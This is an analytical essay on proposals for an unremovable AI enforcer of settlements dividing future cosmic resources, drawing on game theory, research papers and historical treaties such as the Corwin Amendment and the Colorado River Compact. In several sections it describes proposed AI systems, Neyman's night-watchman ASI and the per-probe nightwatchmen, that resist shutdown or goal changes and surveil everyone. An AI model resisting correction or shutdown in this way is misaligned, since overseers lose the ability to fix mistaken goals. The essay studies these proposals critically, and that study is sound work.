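# When an AI enforces a settlement that nobody can repeal and its terms prove mistaken

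## Why would rivals want an AI enforcer that none of them can remove?

Several researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have proposed that rival states, or groups with different moral values, reach an early agreement on how to divide future resources and then build an AI system to enforce it on all of them. Those resources include the energy of the Sun and, later, other star systems. The proposals assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Many also assume an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a small lead could become an overwhelming one.

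A settlement is an agreement that divides future resources or powers among parties with different values. A party is a state, group or person that the settlement binds and entitles to a share. The enforcer is the AI system that applies the terms, by force if necessary. It is unremovable when no party or coalition of parties can switch it off, replace it or reprogram it outside the settlement's own rules. The case for an unremovable enforcer starts from what a deal is worth before anyone has won and what happens to the deal afterwards, though most negotiators would balk at the idea.

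### The value of an early deal

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Both expect that, without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the other, and both think each side is equally likely to gain it. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1.

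Suppose each power's utility from r units of resources is log₁₀(r), so a tenfold increase always adds the same utility. Winning then has a utility of 4 and losing a utility of 0, so an even gamble between them has an expected utility of 2. Each power would value that gamble as much as a guaranteed 100 units, since log₁₀(100) = 2, while an even split would guarantee it 5,000.

The whole gain comes from the diminishing returns in that utility function. A power for which the ten-thousandth unit was worth as much as the first would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and have no reason to sign. This matters for settlements between value systems because, under some moral views, each additional unit of a good thing is worth as much as the last. However, the example leaves out losses from the race itself, and a destructive race would make a deal attractive even to a party without diminishing returns.

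The gain also depends on the odds. If one power has a chance p of winning, it will accept no less than 10^(4p) units, and its rival will accept no less than 10^(4(1−p)). The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after both minimums are met.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
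| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both powers prefer an even split to the gamble as long as each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but its terms heavily favour the leader. Waiting reduces the surplus from a deal on average. If both powers reason well from shared information, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, and because the surplus is largest at even odds, a shift away from them reduces it more than an equal shift towards them increases it. As with insurance, the parties have to agree before the outcome is known, and they have most reason to write the terms when they know least about what they are dividing.

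### Why the winner would break it

If one power pulls ahead after signing, the even split gives it 5,000 units, a utility of about 3.7. Trying to seize everything gives it a utility of 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so on these numbers the attempt has the higher expected utility once the chance of success passes roughly 92.5%. The leader would have refused an even split before signing at the same threshold, so signing has not changed its choice.

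States often keep their agreements because breaking them brings sanctions and a bad name. A state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage can ignore both. The defection problem is that a party that becomes strong enough to gain by breaking the settlement has reason to do so, and all parties know this when they sign. If everyone expects the agreement to fail, nobody has a reason to stop racing. *Law-Following AI 3* adds that states and companies act only through agents, so if a party cannot show convincingly that its agents will carry out the agreement, the other side will hesitate to sign.

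Rivals could try to manage without an enforcer. The Forethought paper describes a repeated game in which both powers grow in proportion to each other and each retaliates against small violations, roughly as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. This works only if each side can observe the other's strength, no single defection can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The second condition is the hardest to meet in an intelligence explosion. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* concedes that a power might amass the decisive technologies in secret, and that the balance could be too fragile.

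### The enforcers on offer

The paper's first alternative is an AI system that binds its own builder. A state could hand decisions about retaliation to AI systems that would strike back even when doing so no longer served any purpose. This would be a more refined version of Dead Hand, the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation. Or each state could build the terms into AI-controlled systems able to damage the state itself badly enough to make cheating unprofitable, and let its rival inspect them. Inspection is the weak point, because a rival that could not find hidden weapons might also fail to find out what a piece of software would really do.

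*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder version of such an enforcer, AI agents that carry out their state's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. According to the paper, agreements on advanced AI face three hurdles: monitoring so intrusive that it exposes secrets, promises to share AI's benefits that are hard to enforce later, and loopholes that agents might exploit. Treaty-following agents might ease all three. They can be removed, though, since a state that had grown strong enough could presumably deploy other agents instead.

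A third party would take that option away. The United States and China could together create an impartial military, strong enough to deter either of them, and put it under AI systems whose goal is to apply the terms. Nobody has built a world police force of this sort with human officers, partly because whoever captured it would win everything. The Forethought paper argues that the motives of an AI designed by both sides could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The argument depends on whether this can be done in practice. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that each country would have to verify that all the law-enforcement and military AI systems and robots in both countries are aligned with the treaty. He thinks this is possible given future advances in interpretability, the study of how to read an AI's goals and reasoning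 from its internal workings.

Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would give the enforcer a narrower job. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The night-watchman is the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that only protects people from violence and theft. Neyman's system would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, and attempts to build a rival AI of comparable power. It would also improve itself so that other systems could be allowed to become more capable. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed on beforehand.

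Neyman wants this system to block early claims to space and leave all division of it to a later, wiser negotiation. A reader replying to the post questions whether this is possible. War is the last resort behind today's negotiations, the reader argues, so an AI that rules out war has to leave some other fallback in its place. Existing property rights could serve on Earth, but unclaimed space has no such default, so the founders might have to settle some questions of division at the outset.

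The most far-reaching version puts an enforcer on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system. It appears in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes and develops the idea. The argument is that news of one galaxy conquering another might take millions of years to reach the neighbours, so punishment would be useless and conquest would have to be prevented locally. Each nightwatchman would therefore hold a decisive strategic advantage within its own star system, monitor industry and new AI systems there, and let no probe depart without a copy of itself.

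These systems would enforce a code that includes property rights, so here the enforcer does guard a division of property. Forethought explains in a footnote that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. The proposal includes rules for updating the nightwatchmen and perhaps for switching them off. Forethought still calls it a lock-in event and lists the possibility of a bad code among its main drawbacks. The code could close off moral progress if it is too broad and too hard to update, but rogue actors could rewrite it if it is too easy to update.

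### How long could such an institution last?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) argues that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper is partly about bargains between rivals, in which groups that disagree about values could design AI systems around a compromise and empower those systems to enforce it. Mistaken terms in such a bargain could therefore last far longer than they would if the enforcer were likely to break down within a few decades.

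They argue that an institution could protect its goals from random damage by storing many digital copies, because the chance that a majority are corrupted falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Computation can be protected the same way, by having several machines perform each step and using the most common answer. Copies spread across the Earth, and eventually across space, would survive any local disaster, leaving only worldwide catastrophe and deliberate attack as threats.

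Perfect storage does not stop an AI from changing as it learns, and an AI that runs anything has to learn. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resets to address this. For a difficult decision, the institution could start up the original version of the system, which has had no chance to drift. It could also brief several such copies in different ways and compare their verdicts. It could often reset the systems doing everyday work to a thoroughly tested state, and have other systems with less exposure to whatever might have changed them supervise their work.

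The last part of the argument is that the institution could dominate everyone else. With AI systems doing every essential task, it would need no human soldiers or officials who might mutiny. Its loyal systems could far outnumber everyone else, and it could carry out enough surveillance to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space. An alien civilisation might be too strong for it. Cybersecurity is also uncertain, since a highly centralised world might be open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive.

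The arguments about storing information and fending off disruption seem solid to them. They are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals, because nobody has an argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since a civilisation could last that long by simply stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely possible than not, and they put the chance at no less than 20%. They are describing what someone with AGI could build after solving the problem of giving it the intended goals, and they only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to build it.

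The economist Robin Hanson had already criticized the general idea of value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. He argues that immortality does not bring stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and software "consistently rots" even though it never dies of old age. He also doubts that any single power will take over the world, because the only route he finds in the book is a sudden leap by one AI, which he considers unlikely. Even if one did, he says, it would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

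The doubt about takeover counts for less against a settlement, because the strongest powers would install the enforcer together and nobody would have to conquer the rest. The objection about drift is stronger, and it concerns the step about which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least certain. Resets and supervision are a serious answer to it, but nobody has tried them over even one human lifetime. The objection about aliens offers little reassurance, because people could still live under a mistaken clause for a billion years.

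### Faithful to the wrong terms

A settlement can fail even when its AI enforcer interprets the terms correctly, applies them exactly and resists every attempt to bend them. The terms themselves may be wrong because of bad measurement, moral error or a concept that no longer fits the world. This differs from most worries about powerful AI, which concern systems that pursue goals their makers never intended.

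Arguing against early claims to space, Neyman imagines that in 1700 England had signed a treaty giving the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He would call that treaty illegitimate today, partly because the signatories did not speak for later generations and partly because they had no idea what they were giving up. People today could ignore such a treaty, but not if an enforcer had been upholding it since 1700, and the more effective the enforcer, the less they could do. Such an institution might also prevent people from discovering that it was wrong. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that a value system that would prove incoherent on reflection could stay stable if the institution prevented philosophical progress.

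This report assumes a faithful enforcer, though nobody knows how to build one. In August 2026, Forethought acknowledged that perfect reliability is not achievable today and said it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. *Treaty-Following AI* lists agents that act beyond their principals' intent or control among the technology's emerging risks. The assumption is still useful because it isolates the mistakes that better engineering would not fix.

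The enforcer also departs sharply from a current aim of AI safety research. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists "corrigibility" and "control" alongside the work of giving AI systems good values. A corrigible system lets its overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down, which matters because they may have specified its goals badly. In their summary of the *AI 2040* scenario, Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox likewise describe a cautious decade that keeps the whole arrangement reversible.

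An unremovable enforcer has to block this kind of correction when it comes from a single party. A party that could switch the system off to repair a bad clause could also switch it off to take the other 5,000 units, and the enforcer would have no simple way to tell the two apart. The parties could agree that the switch works only when they all use it together, but a party that gains from the mistake could then refuse, or ask for a larger share in return for its consent.

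## In what ways can a term turn out to be mistaken?

A party that asks to change the settlement may have found a mistake in it, or may only have lost out under a fair deal. Suppose two people bet $100 on a coin toss. The loser regrets the bet, but if the coin was fair, neither made a mistake. Now suppose the coin was weighted to come up heads 70% of the time, and neither person knew. Whoever backed tails stood to lose $40 on average, so backing tails was a bad bet even if tails came up.

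*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* distinguishes ex post regret from ex ante mistakes. Ex post regret is regret about how things turned out, and someone is likely to feel it in any wager or insurance contract. An ex ante mistake is a flaw in the original decision that a wiser or better-informed person would recognise whatever the outcome. The paper's example is someone who sells a claim to future resources because they can't imagine needing so much, and later sees everything they could have done with it.

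Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets. They sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Some sellers presumably needed the cash badly enough that selling made sense, but many must have had little idea what they were giving up.

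The distinction is harder to draw when the false belief concerns the risk that the parties wanted to share. Suppose that after the United States and China agreed to the even split of 10,000 units, evidence showed that America's chance of winning everything had been 95%. American officials could say that they had signed on a false premise and should have held out for at least 6,310 units. But both powers signed because neither knew who would win, and the split would insure neither of them if better information about the odds were enough to reopen it. A reasonable test is whether the parties treated the question as open when they signed. If they did, and shared the risk, the loser had bad luck, but the term is mistaken if it rests on something false that they took for granted.

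Courts already release people from some contracts because of a mistake, but the Forethought paper points out that poor judgement alone isn't enough. It suggests that early deals could be easier to void if a party had seriously misjudged the terms given what was knowable at the time. That test would still exclude errors that nobody could have avoided. A settlement that might last for millions of years needs a wider notion of mistake, because a bad term harms people just as much when those who wrote it were blameless.

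### What causes a mistake, and who pays for it

A drafting error puts something in the text that no party meant, such as a misplaced decimal point. A wrong measurement misleads the parties about what they are dividing, for instance how much energy a star will yield. In a moral error, the parties meant what they wrote and may have had all their facts right, but the term is still wrong. A term can also rely on a word, such as "person", that no longer refers to anything definite.

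Some kinds of mistake are much easier to prove than others. Negotiating records can reveal a drafting error, and better instruments can reveal a bad measurement. Moral errors are harder to prove because no instrument detects them. When a concept used in a term no longer applies clearly, there may be no fact about what the term now requires.

Whatever caused a mistake, whether the parties will want to fix it depends on who loses by it. Suppose two parties, A and B, each receive 50 units under a settlement that bans a type of solar collector, which both wrongly believe to be dangerous. Without the ban, each would receive 60. The ban is a wasteful term, because correcting it would make every party better off.

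In a lopsided term, one party gets more than the parties intended. A and B might agree to split 100 units evenly, but a surveying error gives A territory worth 70 and B territory worth 30. A term can also harm outsiders, who have no say in revising it. A and B might each receive 50 units and be happy, while a third group is 30 units worse off than it would have been with no settlement. Suppose a change that leaves A and B with 5 fewer units each would end the harm.

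| Kind of term | As written | After correction | Who loses by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | A 50, B 50 | A 60, B 60 | Nobody |
| Lopsided | A 70, B 30 | A 50, B 50 | A loses 20 |
| Harms outsiders | A 50, B 50, outsiders −30 | A 45, B 45, outsiders 0 | A and B lose 5 each |

Wasteful terms should be the easiest to correct, but the parties may still disagree over how to divide the 20 extra units. A might hold out for 65 against B's 55 instead of accepting an even division. Correcting the lopsided term creates nothing extra to divide, and B can't win A's consent through compensation, because giving A the 20 units it would lose restores the 70/30 split. Correcting the term that harms outsiders raises the total from 70 units to 90, which is more than enough to compensate A and B. But the outsiders would have to provide the compensation, and they may own nothing that A and B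 want.

### The Corwin Amendment

In 1861 the United States Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have harmed outsiders and was supposed to be permanent. When Congress met in late 1860, the Southern states were threatening to secede, and both houses formed committees to look for a compromise over slavery. In January a House committee proposed an amendment protecting slavery but could not get the two-thirds majority it needed. On February 26, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio offered his own text.

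The National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020) reproduces the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any constitutional amendment giving Congress the power to "abolish or interfere, within any state, with the domestic institutions thereof". The text does not use the word "slavery", but its final clause says these institutions include that "of persons held to labor or service" under a state's laws.

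The first House vote, on February 27, was 123 to 71 in favour, short of two-thirds. The next day the House reconsidered and passed the text by 133 to 65. Ohio Civil War Central's *Corwin Amendment* suggests, given this reversal, that there may have been some arm-twisting overnight. The Senate debated the amendment through the night of March 3 and, according to The Gettysburg Compiler's *The Corwin Amendment* (2017), passed it at around 5:20 in the morning on March 4 by 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds. President James Buchanan signed it just before leaving office, although presidents have no part in approving amendments. Abraham Lincoln, who took office the same day, said in his inaugural address that he had "no objection" to the amendment "being made express and irrevocable", as HistoryNet records, and he sent it to the states.

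The Southern states were already leaving by then, and none ratified it. Ohio and Maryland did, but both later rescinded. National Archives staff mention some evidence that Kentucky and Rhode Island also approved it, but have found no documents showing that either state sent in a ratification.

The Corwin Amendment would have become the Thirteenth Amendment if enough states had ratified it. It would have denied Congress any power over slavery within the states and blocked later amendments from granting that power. According to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, Corwin also wanted to make the amendment itself unamendable. It is doubtful that his wording achieved this, because it does not expressly forbid repealing the amendment first and then abolishing slavery. *America's Amoral Constitution*, a law review article, takes the broader view that every rule in the US Constitution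 can be amended. A faithful AI enforcer that knew what Corwin intended would presumably have blocked the repeal as well.

The Thirteenth Amendment that Americans adopted did the opposite, abolishing slavery throughout the country except as punishment for a crime. It also gave Congress the power to enforce the ban. Congress passed the amendment in the last months of the Civil War, and it reached the required three-quarters of the states on December 6, 1865, when Georgia became the 27th to ratify it.

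The Corwin Amendment is evidence that politicians hoping to avoid a war will offer to make an injustice to other people permanent. The parties to a settlement over the long-term future would be under similar pressure. The amendment is a poor example of a moral error that nobody could have recognised at the time, because many Americans in 1861 knew that slavery was wrong, and enslaved people knew it best of all. Americans corrected the error only after four years of fighting, which an enforcer built to keep the peace would also have prevented.

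### How common are mistakes?

National constitutions give a rough idea of how long founding terms last when people can discard them. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to identify every major constitutional change in every independent state since 1789. They counted 792 new constitutions, of which 192 were still in force in 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half were gone by age 18, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. Regional averages ranged from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. The legal scholar Richard Albert, interviewed in The Sun Magazine's *Made to Be Broken*, gives an average of 43 years for democracies.

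The researchers count a constitution as replaced rather than amended when people revise it without following its own amendment procedure. By that definition, and counting formal suspensions, roughly three-quarters of the constitutions in their data ended outside their own rules. The US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation this way. The Articles left the national government unable to raise taxes for the common defence or to issue currency. The delegates who were supposed to amend them ignored their instructions and wrote a new document, which an AI enforcing the Articles would have prevented.

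Many constitutions fell to wars, coups or ambitious leaders, so these figures can't be read as a count of mistakes. President Getúlio Vargas scrapped Brazil's 1934 constitution after three years because its term limit would have prevented his re-election, which is little evidence that the limit was wrong. Other provisions become outdated. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph.

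Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, while one that was one standard deviation harder had a 13% chance. Their explanation is that leaders who find a constitution in their way will amend it if they can and replace it if they can't. Some of these amendments are sensible updates, but several Latin American presidents used amendments to lift their own term limits. A flexible constitution may therefore survive because people corrected it or because powerful people changed it to serve themselves, and we can't tell which from its lifespan alone.

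The effect of the written rule is disputed. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that the choice of rule predicts constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", roughly its habits in amending. The link between flexibility and endurance would also disappear under an enforcer that nobody could remove, because people would still have reasons to replace a rigid settlement but couldn't act on them.

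Moral errors are harder to count because the people making them usually can't see them. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably committing a serious, large-scale wrong without knowing it, and that many of its members share responsibility. His first argument is that almost every past society had terrible moral blind spots, though most people in those societies thought their values were sound. The Romans, for example, considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

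Williams's second argument is that at least one of our moral judgements is probably wrong, even if we are confident in each. If we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent judgements, such as that our prisons are not catastrophically unjust and that we do not owe far more to the world's poor, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. He regards this as conservative because the full list would be much longer and some possible errors exclude each other. For example, we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

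The result depends heavily on how the errors are related. If no two of the 15 errors could occur together, the chance of some error would be 75%. If they all had a single source, so that we were wrong about all 15 or none, it would be 5%. Williams also assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts we can get wrong. Someone who rejects this can still worry that the parties will come to regret a term after more thought, but can't assume that they are heading towards a correct answer.

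A settlement could also involve fewer moral judgements than a whole society's way of life. With three judgements instead of 15, the same calculation gives a 14% chance of at least one error, which is still a lot of risk for a term that may last a million years. Williams advises treating intellectual progress as urgent and staying flexible, so that society can change course quickly once it finds the error. The parties to an unremovable settlement would deliberately give up much of that flexibility.

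### Would superintelligent advisers draft better terms?

People wrote all of these documents without AI, but those who draft a settlement might have far better advice. According to Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, advanced technology could drastically reduce "unforced errors in leaders' plans". Advanced AI advisers could test a draft against an enormous number of possible situations and recheck every measurement behind it. They would probably catch nearly all drafting errors and a good share of the factual ones.

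Rivals have the most reason to sign early, when the best AI advisers may not exist yet. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also suggests that the people responsible for a deal might not fully trust or understand the AI advice they receive. And a party's adviser may have no reason to speak up for outsiders unless somebody asks it to.

In *AI 2040*, the scenario that puts a nightwatchman on every spacecraft, the delegates have superintelligent advisers when they negotiate a treaty for space. The supplement says these systems may need considerable reflection to work out exactly what counts as torture or slavery. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about philosophy and AI, argued that if the advisers can solve those problems, they could probably solve most other important philosophical problems with slightly more time. He asked why the delegates would not have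 them work out all of morality first, including what an ideal intergalactic civilisation would look like, and negotiate the treaty afterwards. He also objected that the plan does not explain how the AI systems became good at philosophy, as if this came automatically with superintelligence.

One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, replying that the AI systems might well be able to solve nearly all of these problems and that using them to do so is basically the right move. The author said the treaty was meant to show in concrete detail what the solutions might look like. The author also accepted that making AI systems this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The scenario relies on a long period in which many people have access to AI systems of roughly human ability and hopefully make progress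 on the problem.

Settling philosophy first would be the best protection against moral error if it worked, but it could make a deal between rivals harder to reach. Parties with different values may be willing to compromise partly because none of them knows whose values will prove right. If the advisers' answer favoured one side, that side might offer the others less, and the others might not accept the answer. The Forethought paper observes that moral questions, unlike mathematical ones, are rarely settled firmly enough to compel agreement. The delegates could wait years for an answer that some of them then reject, and would still have to decide whether to sign.

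## What happens to a division of resources when the science behind it changes?

A settlement over the long-term future would divide resources that nobody has measured well, and people would keep measuring them for as long as it lasted. Better measurements can show that a split that seemed even is lopsided, even if every party acted in good faith. Spain and Portugal had this problem with the line they drew through the Atlantic in 1494, and seven American states have it now with the water of the Colorado River. Parties dividing the galaxies would also have to choose which resources to count, and physicists still disagree about how much some of them are worth.

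### A line that nobody could find

Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Fifteen months later, in the Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Spain could claim newly found lands to the west of it and Portugal those to the east. Neither the people who already lived in those lands nor any other European power took part in the talks.

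The treaty did not fix the length of a league or name the island to measure from. To find their longitude, sailors had to compare local time with the time at a known place, and nobody built a clock that kept time reliably enough at sea until around 1760. The two crowns planned a joint expedition to settle the line within ten months, but it never sailed. Over the next few decades, mapmakers and official experts put the line anywhere from about 42.5 to almost 50 degrees west, a spread of roughly 800 kilometres at the equator.

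The treaty also left the far side of the globe undivided. This hardly mattered until both crowns reached the Moluccas, islands in present-day Indonesia that were then almost the world's only source of cloves. Portuguese ships arrived from the west in 1512, and what remained of Ferdinand Magellan's Spanish expedition arrived from the east in 1521. Both sides then argued as though the line continued over the poles and gave each of them 180 degrees.

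A common modern estimate puts the Atlantic line at about 46.6 degrees west. Its continuation would lie at 133.4 degrees east, so the main clove islands, at about 127.4 degrees east, would fall six degrees inside the Portuguese half. Moving the Atlantic line six degrees further west would have given Portugal more of Brazil but put the Moluccas on the border. Portugal therefore wanted the line further west in South America and further east in Asia, and Spain wanted the reverse, but no single line could satisfy either of them.

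In 1524 the crowns sent astronomers, pilots and lawyers to Badajoz and Elvas, two towns on their shared border, to decide who owned the Moluccas. Each delegation brought maps and globes that placed the islands in its own half, and the meeting broke up without a decision. Five years later Charles V of Spain needed money for a war. In the Treaty of Zaragoza he sold Portugal his claim to the islands for 350,000 ducats and accepted a new line 17 degrees east of them. He could cancel the sale by repaying the money, which would have revived both sides' earlier claims, but he never did.

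By modern measurements, Portugal paid for islands that were already on its side. This was not obviously a mistake, because both kings knew the longitude was uncertain, and the payment ended a dispute that no evidence available in 1529 could have settled.

Neither side kept to the lines for long. Spain began to colonise the Philippines in 1565, although they lay on the Portuguese side of the Zaragoza line. Portuguese settlers moved far to the west in Brazil, especially between 1580 and 1640, when one king ruled both countries and had little reason to police the border. In the Treaty of Madrid of 1750, the crowns abandoned the old lines and agreed that each would mostly keep the land it already occupied, with rivers and mountains marking the boundary in South America.

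Renegotiation let Spain and Portugal replace a line nobody could locate with visible borders. It also rewarded the side that had taken more land in defiance of the line, which in South America was Portugal. It could be brutal to people who had no part in the negotiations. Under the Madrid treaty, Spain agreed to hand over seven mission towns and ordered the Guaraní people living there to leave. Many refused, and Spanish and Portuguese troops together crushed their resistance in 1756. The crowns cancelled the treaty in 1761, but a later agreement restored much of its border.

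Other European powers never accepted the division. England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497, and French, English and Dutch settlers later founded colonies on land that Spain claimed under the treaty. In 1605 the Dutch, who were not party to Portugal's 350,000-ducat settlement with Spain, began to drive the Portuguese out of the Moluccas.

### More water on paper than in the river

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 assigns 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough for roughly three households for a year. As Colorado Politics reports in *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026), the negotiators estimated that the river could supply at least 15 million acre-feet a year, but they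 based this on a period when it ran well above average. Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that lower estimates were available at the time and that the negotiators preferred not to use them.

A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet, which brings the total to 16.5 million. Since 2000, the river's natural flow, before anyone takes water out, has averaged about 12.4 million. The states disagree about who must go without the other 4.1 million.

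They disagree about a clause in which the Upper Basin states promise that they "will not cause the flow of the river" to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years at the point where the basins meet. The Lower Basin reads this as a guaranteed delivery, while the Upper Basin reads it as a limit on its own use, which it hasn't broken if drought reduced the flow. Wyoming Public Media's *Colorado and Nevada negotiators throw cold water on parts of federal plan* (2026) quotes Nevada's chief negotiator, John Entsminger, calling the Compact "inherently ambiguous".

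Suppose each basin takes all the water it can under the reading that favours it, and the two share the duty to deliver water to Mexico equally. Under the Lower Basin's reading, the Upper Basin has to send down an average of 8.25 million acre-feet a year, which is 7.5 million for the Lower Basin plus half of Mexico's share. The table gives the results in millions of acre-feet a year, leaving out evaporation and the smaller rivers that join further downstream.

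| Reading of the Compact | Upper Basin gets | Lower Basin gets | Mexico gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agreements promise, before the duty to Mexico | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Guaranteed delivery, flow of 12.4 | 4.15 | 6.75 | 1.5 |
| No liability for drought, flow of 12.4 | 6.75 | 4.15 | 1.5 |
| Equal shares of the flow that remains | 5.45 | 5.45 | 1.5 |

Depending on the reading, 2.6 million acre-feet a year goes to one basin or the other. The third row is an extreme case, because the Upper Basin has never used close to its full share. According to Colorado Politics, it used an average of 3.8 million acre-feet a year between 2020 and 2024, while the Lower Basin used 6.5 million. With a flow of 12.4 million, the Upper Basin could keep using 3.8 million and still meet the guarantee.

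That margin disappears as the river shrinks. Colorado Politics' *With guidelines expiring, the feds release a draft plan* (2026) reports a federal projection that the river's flow will be 11 million acre-feet a year by 2060. If the Upper Basin still used 3.8 million then, only 7.2 million would flow downstream, 1.05 million short of the guarantee. On the Lower Basin's reading, the Upper Basin would have to cut its use by more than a quarter. On the other reading, the Lower Basin and Mexico would absorb the shortfall.

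The shortfall may already have begun. Under the Lower Basin's reading, deliveries must total 82.5 million acre-feet over ten years. Brenda Burman, the head of Arizona's main canal system, says ten-year deliveries fell below that total for the first time in the year that ended in September 2026 (*CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts*). Upper Basin officials answer that the weather, not the Upper Basin, depleted the river.

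The states can't simply correct the numbers, because the Compact is a contract that their legislatures and Congress approved. No state can change its obligations to the others on its own, and all the signatories must agree to end the Compact. Any correction would take water from someone who was promised it in writing, so at least one state will usually have reason to refuse.

Most of the bargaining has therefore been over the operating rules for the river's two big reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell. The federal government can set those rules without rewriting the Compact, and the current ones expire at the end of 2026. The states missed two deadlines for replacing them, in November 2025 and February 2026. In June, the acting head of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, said that three of its proposals had failed and that the seven states could not agree even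 on a two-year deal (Colorado Politics, *With no 7-state deal, federal agency turns to 10-year Colorado River strategy*, 2026).

The government then imposed its own plan, which it will update every two years until 2036. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) describes mandatory cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet for the Lower Basin and only voluntary targets totalling 200,000 acre-feet for the Upper Basin. Negotiators on both sides disliked the two-year updates. Colorado's negotiator said she found constant renegotiation "difficult to fathom", and Entsminger called it a bad plan.

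Nevada sued the federal government in August, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. They argue that officials failed to study the harm the cuts would do. KJZZ's *Arizona moves to join Colorado River lawsuit alongside Nevada* (2026) notes that this suit will not put the Compact itself before the Supreme Court. One state would probably have to sue another to do that. Arizona has not done so but says it still could.

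Meanwhile, the three Lower Basin states have tried to share the cuts among themselves, since the federal plan would hit Arizona hardest. Their proposal requires California to save 440,000 acre-feet. According to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026), the agency that supplies Los Angeles and San Diego hoped farm districts would cover half of this and offered to pay them, but the districts did not accept. In late November the states sent the federal government a draft anyway. The Imperial Irrigation District, which uses more of the river than anyone else and has strong legal rights to it, was not part of the agreement.

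As of December 2, Arizona's legislature still had to approve the deal, which is due to start on January 1, 2027 (KJZZ, *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains*, 2026). The seven states still have no common agreement. California's trouble also matters for larger settlements, because a party can agree to a correction and then find that its own members won't carry it out.

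### How many galaxies are there to divide?

The parties to a division of the cosmos would know far less about what they were dividing than the states knew about the river. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe people could ever affect. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and on the standard model of cosmology the expansion will keep speeding up, so a light signal sent from Earth today would never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. These galaxies make up less than 5% of those that astronomers can currently observe.

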